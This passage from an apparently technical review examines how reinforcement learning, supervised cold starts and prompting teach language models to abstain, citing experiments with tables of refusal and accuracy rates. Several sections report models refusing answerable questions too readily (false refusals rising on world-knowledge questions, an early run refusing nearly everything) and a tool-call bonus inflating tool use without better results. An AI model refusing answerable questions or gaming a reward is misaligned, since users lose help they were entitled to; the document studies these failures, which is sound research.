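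Liu and colleagues (2025), whose work Yang summarises, reported that prolonged RL expands the set of problems a model can solve. Yang's comparison includes ProRL v2, a model trained this way. At the response length used in its training, its whole gain on physics came from finishing more answers before running out of tokens. This result does not rule out larger gains elsewhere, because physics made up very little of most models' RL data, and all 20 starting models had already learned to reason at length.

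*New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) offers an explanation that fits both sets of results. If a solution has ten steps and the model gets each one right half the time, it completes the solution about once in 1,000 attempts. If RL raises the success rate of each step to 90%, the model completes the solution 35% of the time. RL could therefore help the model solve new problems by improving steps it already takes, many of which it can practise on easier problems.

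### How many successes a training run needs

Researchers cannot precisely set the starting rate of a behaviour in large models. Sanchez-Corcuera, Zulaika and colleagues avoided this problem in *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* (2026) by training small language models from scratch on nine million text games. In these games, a tool such as a key removes an obstacle such as a locked chest. The usual tool normally works 80% of the time, but in some games it never works and the player must switch to another. For the obstacles in this experiment, switching becomes the better choice after two failures, and the researchers controlled how often the training games showed this switch.

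When the games included the switch in one of every 23 such decisions, nine of ten GRPO runs with small groups learned it. When they included it in at most one of every 232, none of 90 runs did. In those runs, RL reduced the probability of the switch by between a quarter and a half, because trying the usual tool again still earned rewards.

Of 210 runs, 53 learned to switch for all nine kinds of obstacle, 138 for none, and only 19 for some. In one successful run, the model never switched on one kind of obstacle during RL, yet its probability of switching there rose by 93 percentage points. This is the helpful form of the spillover described earlier, and abstention might spread between questions in the same way.

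The best predictor of success was the expected number of groups in which at least one rollout would switch and win, calculated from the starting model. A run had a one-in-ten chance of learning the switch when this number was about 10, an even chance at 35, and a nine-in-ten chance at 80. A behaviour can therefore be too rare for one training budget but not for a larger one. At a frequency of one in 232, none of the earlier runs learned the switch, but 15 of 20 runs with four or eight times the original budget did, close to the 15.1 predicted from the expected number of groups.

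By the earlier estimate, Granite would have sampled about 77 abstentions in a full run on the mathematics problems, almost all in separate groups. Only those with a positive advantage would count as successes. If half did, the run would have had about 38 successful groups, giving the model close to an even chance of learning to abstain. The comparison is very rough, because the number of groups needed depends on the model and the training settings, and Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues used much smaller models. Still, it suggests that repeating the run with several random seeds might give different results.

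### Asking for missing information

Asking a clarifying question is closer to abstention, since the model withholds an answer and says what it needs to know. Current models seldom do this unprompted. *Don't Guess, Ask Wisely* (2026) found that each model it tested asked for clarification on at most 11% of vague requests.

*Beyond Passive Critical Thinking* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2025) trained models to ask for help when a grade-school mathematics problem was missing a necessary number. The prompt told the model to ask for missing information if it could not answer, and another language model played the user who supplied it. Training used GRPO with eight rollouts per problem. A correct final answer received a reward of 1, asking about an incomplete problem added 0.5, and asking about a complete one subtracted 0.5. The table shows results on 1,368 incomplete problems, with both Qwen models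 reasoning before they responded.

| Model | Asked before training | Asked after RL | Asked after supervised examples and RL | Correct after RL | Correct after supervised examples and RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.44% | 91% | 96% | 58% | 74% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.66% | 93% | 97% | 62% | 74% |
| Qwen3-8B | 58% | 99% | 99% | 86% | 83% |

RL alone raised a behaviour from below 1% to above 90%. The Llama model was the instruction-tuned version of the one that had failed to learn backtracking in Countdown. It probably helped that asking was rewarded directly, that guessing on an incomplete problem almost never earned a reward, and that the starting rates were low but not extremely low. By the escape-time formula, a behaviour that starts at 0.66% takes about a twentieth as long to become common as one that starts at 0.03%. Supervised examples raised the two smaller models' rates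 of asking only slightly further but made their final answers correct much more often, perhaps because the models had learned to ask better questions.

Learning was slower when asking questions earned no reward of its own. In *Learning to Learn from Language Feedback with Social Meta-Learning*, Cook, Antognini and colleagues (2026) trained Gemma-3-12B to solve mathematics problems in conversation with a teacher model that knew the answer. Gemma earned a reward only for a correct solution. After supervised training on ordinary examples, it was slow to learn during RL that asking questions was useful. When Cook and colleagues replaced some wrong attempts in the examples with questions, the model asked often from the start of RL and kept asking. On a separate test with incomplete problems, it was more than five times as likely to ask for clarification as it had been before training.

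A model can also lose a learned behaviour during RL. *When to Ask, When to Answer* (2026) started with a model that supervised training had taught to ask as many questions as a dialogue required. After about 8,000 dialogues in one GRPO run, the model stopped asking a second question. By the end, it answered after a single question in 84% of the dialogues that called for two or three.

### Seeking help from tools

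Tool use is a clear example of RL removing a common behaviour that did not increase reward. *PRIOR* (Hu, Lee and colleagues, 2026) trained a model that reads images to zoom in on them and run code. One version learned from examples that each had a single tool call, and another from examples that each had at least four. Both then went through the same RL, which rewarded only correct answers.

| Examples before RL | Used tools before RL | Used tools after RL | Correct before RL, tools available | Correct before RL, no tools |
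|---|---|---|---|---|
| One tool call | 68% | 75% | 59% | 60% |
| Four or more tool calls | 51% | 5% | 43% | 64% |

The model that learned from long chains of tool calls did much worse with tools than without them, so RL could increase reward by removing them. In a simplified analysis, Hu and colleagues consider a model that uses tools with probability I and answers correctly with probability C when it uses them and D when it doesn't. They show that I changes at a rate of I(1 − I)(C − D), which has the same form as the p(1 − p)Δ gradient for abstention. However, their analysis changes probabilities directly, so it omits the second factor of p(1 − p) in the escape-time formula.

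A reward for using tools can make a model use them more often without improving its results. In *Screenshots or Tools?* (2026), a bonus for tool calls raised a computer-using agent's use of spreadsheet tools from 3% to 33% in 23 steps, but its accuracy on new tasks did not improve. None of the agent's 23 calls to a tool for finding and replacing text patterns had the intended effect. *Pixel Reasoner* (2025) describes a similar "learning trap", in which a model avoids visual operations it performs badly and so gets little practice at them.

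### How abstention differs

Abstention has the same sampling problem as these behaviours but requires less skill. Solving a hard problem may take dozens of correct steps, which the model may never sample together, while an abstention takes a few ordinary words that can be the same for every question. Even if Yue and colleagues are right about the limits of RL, those limits do not prevent RL from teaching abstention, because a model that can write "I don't know" at all can write it in response to an unsolved problem in mathematics.

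Backtracking, clarifying questions and tool calls can all lead to a correct answer, so a binary reward can reinforce them, as it did in Countdown, but it never reinforces an abstention.

Knowing when to abstain is the harder skill. An unnecessary abstention gives up a correct answer, while an unnecessary check usually adds only a few words. The success of wrong-answer examples in Countdown may therefore not fully carry over to abstention. Those examples only had to show Llama how to search, but Jha and colleagues placed abstentions at random in their examples, which probably made Granite less selective about when to abstain.

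## Teaching abstention by example before reinforcement learning

Instead of waiting for a model to sample a rare abstention, a developer can write some examples. In a supervised cold start, the developer changes the target response for some training questions to "I don't know" and trains the model to imitate the targets before starting RL. This phase does not depend on what the model samples, so it pushes the model toward a rare response at close to full strength from the first step. However, the developer has to decide which questions get the new label, and the examples can change much more about the model's behavior than how often it abstains.

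### Choosing the questions to relabel

The usual starting point is *R-Tuning* (Zhang, Diao and colleagues, 2023). It ran a pretrained model once on each training question and compared the model's answer with the known one. Questions the model got right went into a "certain" set, and the rest went into an "uncertain" set. In the main version, every question kept its correct answer, followed by "I am sure" for the certain set and "I am unsure" for the uncertain one. A model trained this way still answers every question, so a ternary reward would not count "I am unsure" as an abstention.

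They also tested a version that replaced the answers in the uncertain set with one of 16 phrases, such as "It is impossible to know". This version suits a cold start and is close to what later papers call R-Tuning. On a set of factual questions, a 13-billion-parameter model trained this way answered 44% and got 87% of those right, while the original model got 42% of all the questions right. On exam questions, a 7-billion-parameter model answered only 10% and got 46% of those right. The original model got about 27% of the exam questions right, so nearly three-quarters of the training labels were probably abstentions. The share of abstentions in the training data depends on the model's accuracy, so it can be very large on a hard subject.

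A single attempt is also a noisy test of what a model knows. Wei and colleagues used a stricter test, sampling 256 responses to each question and labeling the question "unknown" only if none was correct. The table shows how likely a question is to be labeled "unknown", given how often the model answers it correctly.

| Model's accuracy on the question | One attempt | None of 8 correct | None of 256 correct |
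|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 99% | 92% | 8% |
| 10% | 90% | 43% | 0% |
| 30% | 70% | 6% | 0% |
| 60% | 40% | 0.1% | 0% |

If the answering threshold is 50%, abstaining has the higher expected reward in the first three rows and answering has the higher expected reward in the last. Labels based on a single attempt are wrong for many questions of both kinds. The 256-sample probe almost never marks a question unknown when the model could answer it, but training on its labels also teaches the model to answer many questions on which RL will later favour abstaining. This is probably the safer error for a cold start, because RL can spread abstention to more questions once the model samples it. A developer who has already drawn 256 samples could also compare the share of correct answers with the threshold.

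*Efficient Agentic Reinforcement Learning with On-Policy Intrinsic Knowledge Boundary Enhancement* (2026) gives some idea of how many questions fall in between. It counted a question as known if at least one of eight attempts without tools was correct. Early in training, 18.1% of the known questions had exactly one correct attempt and 63.4% had four or more, which the paper treats as evidence that the labels are reliable. But more than a third had three or fewer, and a 50% threshold would favour abstaining on most of those.

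Labels also go out of date as the model learns. When Wei and colleagues used their labels to adjust the ternary reward during RL, the average net score (correct minus wrong answers) fell slightly, from 25.6 to 23.2. They attribute the drop to labels that no longer matched the model's knowledge. This is less of a problem for a cold start, which uses the labels only before RL begins.

Zhang and colleagues also tested a version that doesn't need known answers. They sampled ten answers to each question and marked the half of the questions with the least consistent answers as uncertain. This version was generally better than the original at giving correct answers more confidence than wrong ones. However, it would miss questions to which the model consistently gives the same wrong answer.

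### Copied refusals and reasoned refusals

The new target can be a bare "I don't know" or a chain of reasoning that ends in one. Wei and colleagues compared the two without RL afterwards. For the reasoned version, they sampled several attempts at each question from the model itself. If the question was unknown, they kept an attempt that ended in "I don't know". Otherwise, they kept one that reached the correct answer. They trained the models on factual questions, then tested them on the GSM8K mathematics problems.

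| Training targets | Correct | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 83.0% | 16.3% | 0.7% |
| Correct answers only | 16.3% | 83.7% | 0.0% |
| Correct answers and bare refusals | 2.4% | 6.4% | 91.3% |
| The model's own reasoning | 79.5% | 19.6% | 0.9% |

After training on bare refusals, the model began to refuse questions in mathematics, which it had been good at. The refusals were not the only cause of the damage, because training on correct answers alone also ruined its mathematics. That training probably taught the model to answer without reasoning, which makes its answers less reliable and abstaining more reasonable.

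Training on bare refusals also made the model abstain too little on some questions. On questions that offered two candidates, such as which of two things is larger, it abstained 5.8% of the time, down from 10.7% before training. It may have learned to abstain on certain forms of question as well as on facts it didn't know.

Training on the model's own reasoning did less damage than training on bare refusals, but it also taught less abstention. On four sets of factual questions without retrieved documents, it raised Qwen2.5-7B's average abstention rate from about 16% to 28%. Bare refusals raised the rate to 79% and cut the share of correct answers from 23% to 10%. For Llama-3.1-8B, training on the model's own reasoning slightly lowered the abstention rate.

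Collecting a model's own refusals is slow if the model rarely abstains. *BARREL* (Yang, Tu and colleagues, 2025) avoided this by asking GPT-4 to write the reasoning. For a known question, GPT-4 had to find the right answer, compare it with alternatives and confirm it. For an unknown one, it had to pretend not to know, consider several wrong candidates, reject each for lack of evidence, and decline to answer.

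A model can learn to abstain too readily from these examples. After the supervised phase, one model was asked who composed the opera *Turandot*. It considered Puccini but declined to answer because it decided it lacked concrete evidence. After RL, it correctly answered Puccini.

The source of the reasoning seems to matter less once RL has run. Yang and colleagues also had GPT-4 revise the model's own failed attempts instead of writing new examples. After the supervised phase, the revised examples gave 27.0% correct, compared with 31.9% for the new ones. After RL, the revised examples gave 41.2% correct and 33% abstentions, compared with 40.7% and 30% for the new ones.

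### The same reward with and without examples

Yang and colleagues also varied the cold start and the reward separately, so their experiment is one of the best tests of whether RL needs the examples. They used an 8-billion-parameter Llama trained to reason like DeepSeek R1. The model initially abstained on 0.2% of factual questions, which rose to 17.9% after a cold start on about 2,400 answers and 800 refusals. RL then gave +1 for a correct answer and −1 for an error. An abstention scored either −1 or −0.5, depending on the run. With −0.5, answering scores better on average than abstaining when the model has more than a 25% chance of being right.

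| Cold start | Reward for abstaining | Correct after RL | Abstained after RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | same as an error | 50.5% | 0.0% |
| No | −0.5 | 49.9% | 3.0% |
| Yes | same as an error | 48.9% | 0.9% |
| Yes | −0.5 | 40.7% | 29.7% |

Abstention became common only when training included both the examples and the reward. Without the reward, RL removed nearly all the abstentions that the cold start had taught, as the analysis of binary rewards predicts.

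The cold start made the model more cautious without leading it to a policy with higher reward, much as in the mathematics runs by Jha and colleagues. On the test questions, the model in the last row would earn an average reward of about −0.04, and the one in the second row about 0.01. The second row looks like an exploration failure, but these rewards complicate that interpretation.

The results for Qwen3-8B are more convincing. Ordinary RL, with no reward for abstaining, produced 50.6% correct answers and 49.2% wrong ones. The cold start followed by RL with the three-valued reward produced 50.5% correct answers, 19.6% wrong ones and 29.9% abstentions. Under the three-valued reward, these policies would earn an average of about 0.01 and 0.16, so a policy much better than answering everything existed. Yang and colleagues report that GRPO without the cold start failed to teach any of their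 three models to decline reliably.

Even so, the 8-billion-parameter Llama's rise from 0.2% to 3.0% without examples is more progress than it seems, because under the escape-time formula that rise takes about 92% of the time needed to get from 0.2% to 50%. A longer run might have made abstention common, unless the model's growing accuracy had first removed the incentive to abstain.

### Abstain-R1

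*Abstain-R1*, published in April 2026, uses questions that are clear in meaning but can't be answered from the information given. The model has to say "I don't know" and then explain what is missing or ask for it. In one problem, the model is given a condition on x and has to find x² + y, but y is never defined. A correct clarification points out that y is undefined.

Training started from Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a small general-purpose model. The first stage, the cold start, used about 4,600 questions, roughly half of them unanswerable, from 12 of the datasets in AbstentionBench. DeepSeek-V3, a much larger model, wrote the reasoning and response for each question. The second stage was 100 steps of RL with GRPO on SUM mathematics problems, about 30% of them unanswerable, with five rollouts per problem.

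On answerable problems, a correct answer received a reward of 1, a wrong answer 0 and "I don't know" −1. On unanswerable problems, "I don't know" received 0.3 by itself and 1 with a correct clarification, while an answer received 0. A small language model judged each clarification against a reference. Correct formatting added 1 in every case.

This reward does not favour indiscriminate refusal. If the model answered half of the answerable problems correctly and could not tell answerable problems from unanswerable ones, giving a bare refusal instead of an answer would lower its reward by 0.96 on average. Refusing could raise its reward only if it could identify the unanswerable problems.

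The test used about 2,900 questions from the same datasets as the cold start, along with the SUM test problems. The prompt always allowed the model to say "I don't know" and told it to explain why or ask for the missing information. The table shows the main results and several variants.

| Training | Correct on answerable questions | Refused answerable questions | Refused unanswerable questions | Refused with a correct clarification |
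|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 48.8% | 18.8% | 9.4% | 0.6% |
| None, five examples in the prompt | 50.4% | 23.2% | 59.2% | 44.4% |
| Cold start only | 55.4% | 17.3% | 51.9% | 37.0% |
| RL only | 53.3% | 12.5% | 65.1% | 8.5% |
| Cold start and RL | 57.2% | 20.4% | 68.1% | 55.1% |
| Same, no reward for clarifying | 55.9% | 17.2% | 64.5% | 50.2% |
| Same, no unanswerable questions | 67.5% | 0.5% | 4.4% | 3.1% |
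| Supervised training on both sets | 47.1% | 24.1% | 78.4% | 63.6% |

The full method made the 3-billion-parameter model refuse more unanswerable questions than DeepSeek-R1, which refused 52.2% of them and correctly clarified 46.5%. DeepSeek-R1 was still far more accurate on answerable questions, at 78.6%.

For refusal alone, the cold start was hardly necessary. The untrained model refused 9.4% of unanswerable questions, and RL raised this to 65.1% without any examples. The cold start added only three percentage points. This fits the *BARREL* result, where a model that began at 0.2% reached only 3.0%, although the experiments also differ in their questions and rewards.

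RL alone raised correct clarifications from 0.6% to only 8.5%, largely because the model refused more often. The share of refusals with a correct clarification rose only from about 6% to 13%, compared with 81% for the full method. RL may be able to reinforce a behaviour that starts at 9.4% but not one that starts at 0.6%.

However, a clarification has to identify the flaw in a particular question, whereas "I don't know" is the same phrase every time. About half of the cold start's thousands of worked examples showed the model how to clarify, so they may have taught it to find such flaws as well as to clarify more often.

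The prompting result suggests that the untrained model already had much of the skill. With one unanswerable and four answerable examples in the prompt, it correctly clarified 44.4% of unanswerable questions, more than after the cold start alone. RL had therefore failed to bring out a behaviour that the model was capable of and the reward favoured.

The judge used in training probably made this harder. In a sample of 174 clarifications on SUM, OpenAI's o4-mini accepted 153 and the training judge accepted only 61. If 6% of the untrained model's refusals contained a clarification that o4-mini would accept, perhaps one refusal in 40 would have earned the extra reward. *Abstain-R1* gives this sparse reward as a reason for the cold start. The clarification result is good evidence that exploration was slow, but training lasted only 100 steps, and a longer run might have improved the result.

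### Costs of the examples

A cold start can make a model refuse questions it could have answered. In the *Abstain-R1* comparison, the full method refused 20.4% of answerable questions, while RL alone refused 12.5%. The examples came with about eight more points of false refusals and only three more points of correct refusals. If a developer wanted only bare abstentions, RL alone might well be the better choice here, despite its slightly lower accuracy.

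The average also combines very different results across subjects. On mathematics, which made up all of the RL data, the full method cut false refusals from 4.5% to 0.4% and raised accuracy from 46.6% to 71.2%. On world knowledge, false refusals rose from 21.5% to 39.0% and accuracy fell from 42.5% to 37.0%. The cold start had covered both subjects, but the RL penalty for refusing an answerable question applied only to mathematics problems. Without this penalty, false refusals averaged 36.2%, and an early *Abstain-R1* run refused nearly everything until the developers added it.

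Changing the mixture of examples does not remove the trade-off. When Yang and colleagues increased the ratio of known to unknown questions in the supervised phase, their model gave more correct answers but also more wrong ones. The combined share of correct answers and false refusals hardly changed, which suggests that the model had only become more willing to answer. RL, by contrast, increased both correct answers and abstentions. For Qwen3-8B, the cold start lowered accuracy from 42.0% to 37.7%, and RL then raised it to 50.5%.

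A cold start might make a model so cautious that RL cannot recover. Jha and colleagues suggest this about their R-Tuning runs on medical questions, but an abstention rate of about 60% before RL would still leave about three answers in every group of eight responses for RL to reinforce. They also mention lost ability, which is a more likely problem. Excessive caution is a more plausible obstacle for a model like the one Wei and colleagues trained on bare refusals, which solved only 2.4% of the GSM8K problems. If that rate were the same for every problem, only about 18% of groups of eight would contain a correct answer.

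The loss of ability is avoidable. Yang and colleagues trained models whose scores on a mathematics test barely changed, from 81.8% to 81.0% in one case and from 85.6% to 86.8% in another. Their training examples kept the long reasoning that the models already used. They included answers only to questions the model could already get right, because earlier work had found that teaching a model unfamiliar facts encourages it to make things up. For one of the models, they also included some mathematics problems.

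Supervised examples can also teach a model to refuse with a stock phrase and no useful explanation, or leave it unable to refuse when a question is worded differently from the examples. Varying the wording of the refusals may help, but the RL reward then has to count every variant as a refusal. *Abstain-R1* uses one fixed refusal phrase and varies only the clarification, which keeps the reward simple.

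Li, a researcher at the Chinese University of Hong Kong, Shenzhen, argues more broadly that a cold start that overfits to its examples makes the model's responses less varied, which can limit what RL achieves later. Li proposes a fine-tuning method called GEM that preserves more of this variety. The concern applies to abstention because a cold start could make "I don't know" common while making rare correct solutions rarer. Yang and colleagues found no such loss with up to five attempts per question, where their final model still did better than the models they compared it with. But the losses that Yue and colleagues found in mathematics often appeared only with many more attempts, so five are too few to rule out the problem.

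Stopping the supervised phase early is a simple precaution. *Abstain-R1* ran ten passes through the examples but started RL from the model saved after the third. It chose that model by its score on the SUM part of its test, so the reported results on that part may be slightly too high.

### How many examples are enough

The examples only have to make the starting rate of abstention high enough for RL to increase it further. The table applies the earlier formulas to several starting rates, with the escape time again in units of 1/(ηΔ).

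| Starting rate | Groups of eight with an abstention | Escape time |
|---|---|---|
| 0.03% | 0.24% | 3,349 |
| 1% | 8% | 108 |
| 5% | 34% | 25 |
| 10% | 57% | 13 |
| 30% | 94% | 4 |

Raising the starting abstention rate from 0.03% to 5% removes more than 99% of the delay. Raising it further to 30% shortens the delay very little by comparison and risks more false refusals. The model has to abstain at these rates on the questions where abstaining earns more reward on average than answering.

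The published cold starts more than meet this standard. About 800 refusal examples brought the three *BARREL* models to refusal rates of 15–18%, and roughly 2,300 brought the *Abstain-R1* model to refusing 51.9% of unanswerable questions. Jha and colleagues used 30% abstentions in their random relabelling, but suggest 10–20% for that method and 20–30% for R-Tuning. Smaller sets might be enough. Razin and colleagues got most of the benefit from only 1% of their example prompts on a different task, and a single unanswerable example in the prompt triggered refusals in the *Abstain-R1* pilot tests.

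Prompting works better for some models than others, however. Adding a refusal to the prompt's examples raised abstention in the 8-billion-parameter *BARREL* model only from 0.2% to 2.7%. That is still about a fourteenfold increase, and it could mean that far fewer samples are needed to collect a model's own reasoned refusals.

Which examples a developer relabels may matter as much as how many. Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Reweighting to Rewriting*, tested this in supervised training on four models with 1 to 7 billion parameters. They ranked training examples by their effect on abstention using influence functions, which estimate how a chosen behaviour would change if an example were given slightly more weight. They then replaced the responses in 2.5% of the training examples with varied abstentions, leaving the instructions unchanged.

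Rewriting examples from either end of the ranking raised abstention on unanswerable questions more than rewriting the same number of randomly chosen examples. Deleting the selected examples or doubling their weight had weak and inconsistent effects. The response an example teaches therefore seems to matter more than its weight. Luo and colleagues also report that the changes mostly affected abstention and did not degrade the models' other abilities.

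The effect also changed during training. Rewriting the examples ranked as favourable to abstention often produced a large early rise that later faded. Rewriting those ranked as unfavourable often worked more slowly but kept growing, although Gemma3-4B did not follow this pattern. Luo and colleagues did not run RL afterwards, but the fading matters for a cold start because RL depends on how often its starting checkpoint abstains, and a model that abstained often halfway through supervised training may do so much less by the end.

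## Changing what is sampled during reinforcement learning

A developer can change which responses the training program samples from the model during RL, instead of changing the model beforehand with a supervised cold start. The easiest way is to ask for abstentions in the prompt.

### Asking for abstentions in the prompt

Mohamadi and colleagues tested 11 leading models of 2025 with prompts that allowed them to reply "I don't know". Four of the five versions of the prompt also included a penalty of 1, 5, 25 or 100 points for each error. At the highest penalty, a model that gets 95% of problems right would average −4.05 points per problem if it answered everything and 0 if it answered nothing. Yet the models almost never abstained on GSM8K at any penalty. They also never abstained in about 70,000 responses to medical questions that listed "I don't know" as a fifth option.

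GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, was the only dataset on which the penalty clearly affected some models. The 100-point penalty raised GPT-4o's abstention rate from 4.9% to 20.8% and DeepSeek-V3's from 1.6% to 10.9%, compared with the prompt that named no penalty. On one GSM8K problem, DeepSeek-V3 noted an ambiguity, drafted "I don't know" as the safest reply, and then gave a wrong number.

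Mohamadi and colleagues then trained a much smaller model, Qwen3-1.7B, on logic puzzles. Each puzzle has five to seven characters, who each make a statement. The model has to work out which are knights, who always tell the truth, and which are knaves, who always lie. A blind guess is right at most one time in 32. They prompted the model to reply "I don't know" if it was not confident or could not reach a clear answer within the length limit. Each run lasted 312 steps, with 256 puzzles per step and eight rollouts per puzzle. They used GRPO without the division by the standard deviation and without a KL anchor.

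The table gives results for five of the six penalties. Some entries are calculated from the models' scores under different penalties.

| Penalty λ | Answering threshold | Correct | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 84% | 16% | near 0% |
| 1 | 50% | 77.5% | about 3% | 19.5% |
| 5 | 83% | 66% | 0.6% | about 34% |
| 10 | 91% | 56–60% | below 1% | about 40% |
| 20 | 95% | near 0% | near 0% | near 100% |

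(A caption in the paper's appendix puts abstention near zero for every penalty up to 5, which contradicts the main results.)

With a penalty of 1, the model abstained selectively, on about 60% of the hard puzzles (a third of the set) and about 10% of the easy ones. With a penalty of 10, abstention on easy puzzles jumped to 97% around step 80 and then fell back to about 10%, while abstention on hard puzzles stayed above 95%. With a penalty of 20, the model ended up abstaining on every puzzle.

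Many of these abstentions depended on how a particular attempt had gone. Mohamadi and colleagues took the model trained with a penalty of 1 and gave it each puzzle up to 64 times, stopping when it first answered. The share of correct answers rose from 77.5% to 92.5%, and the abstention rate fell to 0.5%. About 79% of the additional answers were correct, well above the 50% threshold. The original abstentions may still have been right, because a model whose reasoning fails on one attempt can solve the puzzle on another.

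### How rare abstention was at the start

How often Qwen3-1.7B abstained before training matters for exploration, but Mohamadi and colleagues say only that it rarely did. The limit on response length probably kept the rate down. At first, about 40% of responses hit the limit, including about 90% of those to hard puzzles, and a response cut off mid-reasoning contains neither an answer nor an abstention. Abstention began to increase once nearly all responses finished in the required format.

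The setup also made rare behaviour easier to reinforce. Each run drew about 640,000 rollouts, so even a constant rate of 0.03% would have produced about 190 abstentions, compared with about 77 in a full run of Granite on mathematics problems. The incentive to abstain was stronger too, because a response that ran over the limit earned −1.5λ. With a penalty of 1, an abstention on a hard puzzle initially earned at least 1.25 more than the average response.

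This is consistent with the results for the frontier models, because those tests used greedy decoding, which always picks the most probable next token. A model could give the "I don't know" option a probability of 10% on every medical question and still never choose it. RL samples at random, so at 10%, more than half of all groups of eight responses would contain an abstention. An instruction that hardly changes a model's greedy answers can therefore still produce abstentions for RL to reinforce. The training run used a different model and task, so it does not prove that the frontier models could have learned the same way.

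Other evidence suggests that prompts can considerably raise how often models abstain. Kirichenko and colleagues found that a system prompt describing when to abstain increased abstention in both reasoning and ordinary models, without making the abstentions much less accurate. *The Yes-Man Syndrome* (2026) tested models that plan actions for robots. With the default prompt, Gemini ER 1.6 abstained 18.2% of the time and GPT-5.4 Mini 15.4%. Adding an abstention policy and examples raised these rates substantially, though many failures remained.

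Even a small increase in how often the model says "I don't know" helps RL. Prompting raised the rate from 0.2% to 2.7% in one *BARREL* model, which would cut the time RL needs to about a twelfth under the escape-time formula.

### When the instruction disappears

If a model abstains during training because the prompt instructs it to, it may learn to abstain only when the prompt mentions abstaining. *Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) tested this. Half of the training prompts included an instruction to say "I don't know" to unanswerable questions. When the test prompts left out the instruction, accuracy on unanswerable questions fell to zero.

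Rare sampling could explain this result. With the instruction, the model would have produced abstentions for training to reinforce. Without it, the model may have produced almost none, so half of the training set would have taught it nothing about abstaining. Other experiments found spillover between questions, but here abstention evidently did not spread from prompts with the instruction to prompts without it. Mohamadi and colleagues report no test of their model without their instruction, so it is unclear whether it would still abstain.

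The paper recommends keeping the instruction in the system prompt after training. This is practical for a developer who controls the prompt, but less so for one who releases a model for others to use. A developer could also phase out the instruction during training. Once the model abstains often with the full instruction, a weaker version might still produce enough abstentions to reinforce.

The prompt also makes rewards harder to compare. *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain* (2026) uses a prompt that allows abstention for TruthRL, the ternary-reward method of Wei and colleagues, but a prompt that only asks for an answer for two of the alternatives. Any difference in how often these models abstain could come from the prompt as well as the reward.

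### Making abstention one of a few choices

A developer can also give the model a shorter list of responses to choose from. Listing "I don't know" as an option probably accounts for much of Granite's higher starting rate of that answer on medical questions.

Che and colleagues went further and restricted the first token of each response to two choices, one for answering and one for refusing. Under this restriction, Qwen2.5-7B answered only 51% of the questions it was able to answer, so abstention was common from the start. Qwen2.5-1.5B, however, still answered questions it knew well nearly every time. Restricting the first token therefore doesn't guarantee a high starting rate of abstention.

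### Inserting an abstention into the group

The training program can also add the abstention itself, for example by sampling seven rollouts from the model and using "I don't know" as the eighth. Every group then contains an abstention, however rarely the model produces one.

The difficulty is that the added response did not come from the policy. Policy-gradient methods estimate how the expected reward would change if the policy changed, and the estimate is correct only if each response appears as often as the policy would produce it. The standard correction, called importance weighting, multiplies a response's update by

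probability under the policy / probability under the process that produced it

Because the abstention is inserted with probability 1, its weight is p, the policy's own probability of abstaining. At p = 0.0003, the weight shrinks the update to 0.03% of its unweighted size. The push on the log-odds of abstaining falls from (1 − p) to p(1 − p) times the advantage, which is the same small factor as before. Insertion with the correct weight therefore ensures that abstentions are sampled, but learning to abstain is still slow.

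GRPO computes its ratios token by token, and most of the correction applies to the opening word, because a model that has written "I don't" is likely to write "know" next. The opening word therefore gets the tiny weight, even though it is the word that training most needs to make more likely.

Without the weight, a group of one inserted abstention and seven wrong answers gives an average push of 0.33 toward abstaining, compared with 0.0008 when the model samples its own abstentions at a rate of 0.03%. Training this way is close to supervised learning, except that the reward still determines whether abstaining becomes more or less likely.

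The unweighted update no longer follows the gradient of expected reward, though, and this matters most on questions the model can answer, where an abstention usually gets a negative advantage. Without insertion, this has little effect because a rare abstention seldom appears in the group. With insertion, an abstention appears in every group, and the update against abstaining does not shrink as abstention becomes rarer. If the model cannot yet tell hard questions from easy ones, the updates from both largely add together, and their average determines whether the model becomes more or less likely to abstain overall.

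On MATH, Granite earned more reward by answering every question than by abstaining on every question, so inserting abstentions without weighting them might have made abstention even rarer until the model learned when abstaining earned more than answering. A developer could avoid this by inserting abstentions only on questions where the model's accuracy is below the answering threshold, and by stopping once the model abstains often enough without them.

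### A test with one forced abstention per group

Wang and colleagues used unweighted insertion in *Mem-π*, where abstaining means giving an agent no hint. Each group has one forced abstention and three hints. The method computes

Δ = reward of the abstention − average reward of the three hints

and gives the token that chooses abstention an advantage of +Δ and each token that chooses a hint an advantage of −Δ. The importance ratio compares only the new policy with the old one, so it starts at 1 and does not correct for the forcing. The push on the log-odds of abstaining therefore has the same sign as Δ and stays substantial even when p is close to zero.

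This is a second possible explanation for the slow run described earlier, in which abstention rose from near zero to only about 21%. Even if the updates were not small, the log-odds of abstaining had further to rise than from an even start, and in many groups the updates lowered them. Before RL, always giving a hint had raised one agent's success on WebArena from 27% to 35%, so abstaining was the worse choice on average.

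Removing the forced abstentions lowered success from 43.1% to 38.3% on WebArena and from 91.6% to 87.1% on ALFWorld, a set of simulated household tasks. These were the largest losses from any change to the RL objective. Wang and colleagues attribute them to a lack of groups that contained both choices. That can be only part of the reason, because at the balanced starting rate of about 50%, nearly 88% of ordinary groups of four would contain both. The comparison run also seems to have reverted to standard GRPO, which does not treat the choice to abstain and the wording of the hint separately. The result is therefore stronger evidence for the whole method than for forced abstentions alone.

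### Prefixes and hints

Researchers have mostly used prefixes and hints for reasoning problems that a model fails on every attempt. *Do Not Step Into the Same River Twice* (2025) calls the resulting standstill exploration stagnation and links it to drawing every rollout from the current policy. A prefix avoids the standstill by giving the model the first part of a solution to complete. A hint adds information to the prompt.

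A prefix suits reasoning better than abstention. Given half of a proof, the model can practise the second half, and the developer can gradually shorten the prefix. The only hard part of an abstention is starting it. If the training program supplies "I don't" and leaves those words out of the update, as it would for any prefix the model isn't meant to imitate, the model learns only to write "know", which it could already do. If the update includes those words, they need the same weighting as any other inserted response. A prefix might help more if it stopped just before the decision to abstain, for example after reasoning that shows a condition is missing.

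A hint such as "this problem may have no solution" works like the instruction to abstain. The model samples its response from the prompt with the hint, so training on that response can make abstention more likely when the hint is present. To train the model to abstain without the hint, the developer has to treat the response as if it came from the prompt without it, which again requires the ratio of the response's probabilities under the two prompts.

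### Larger groups and higher temperatures

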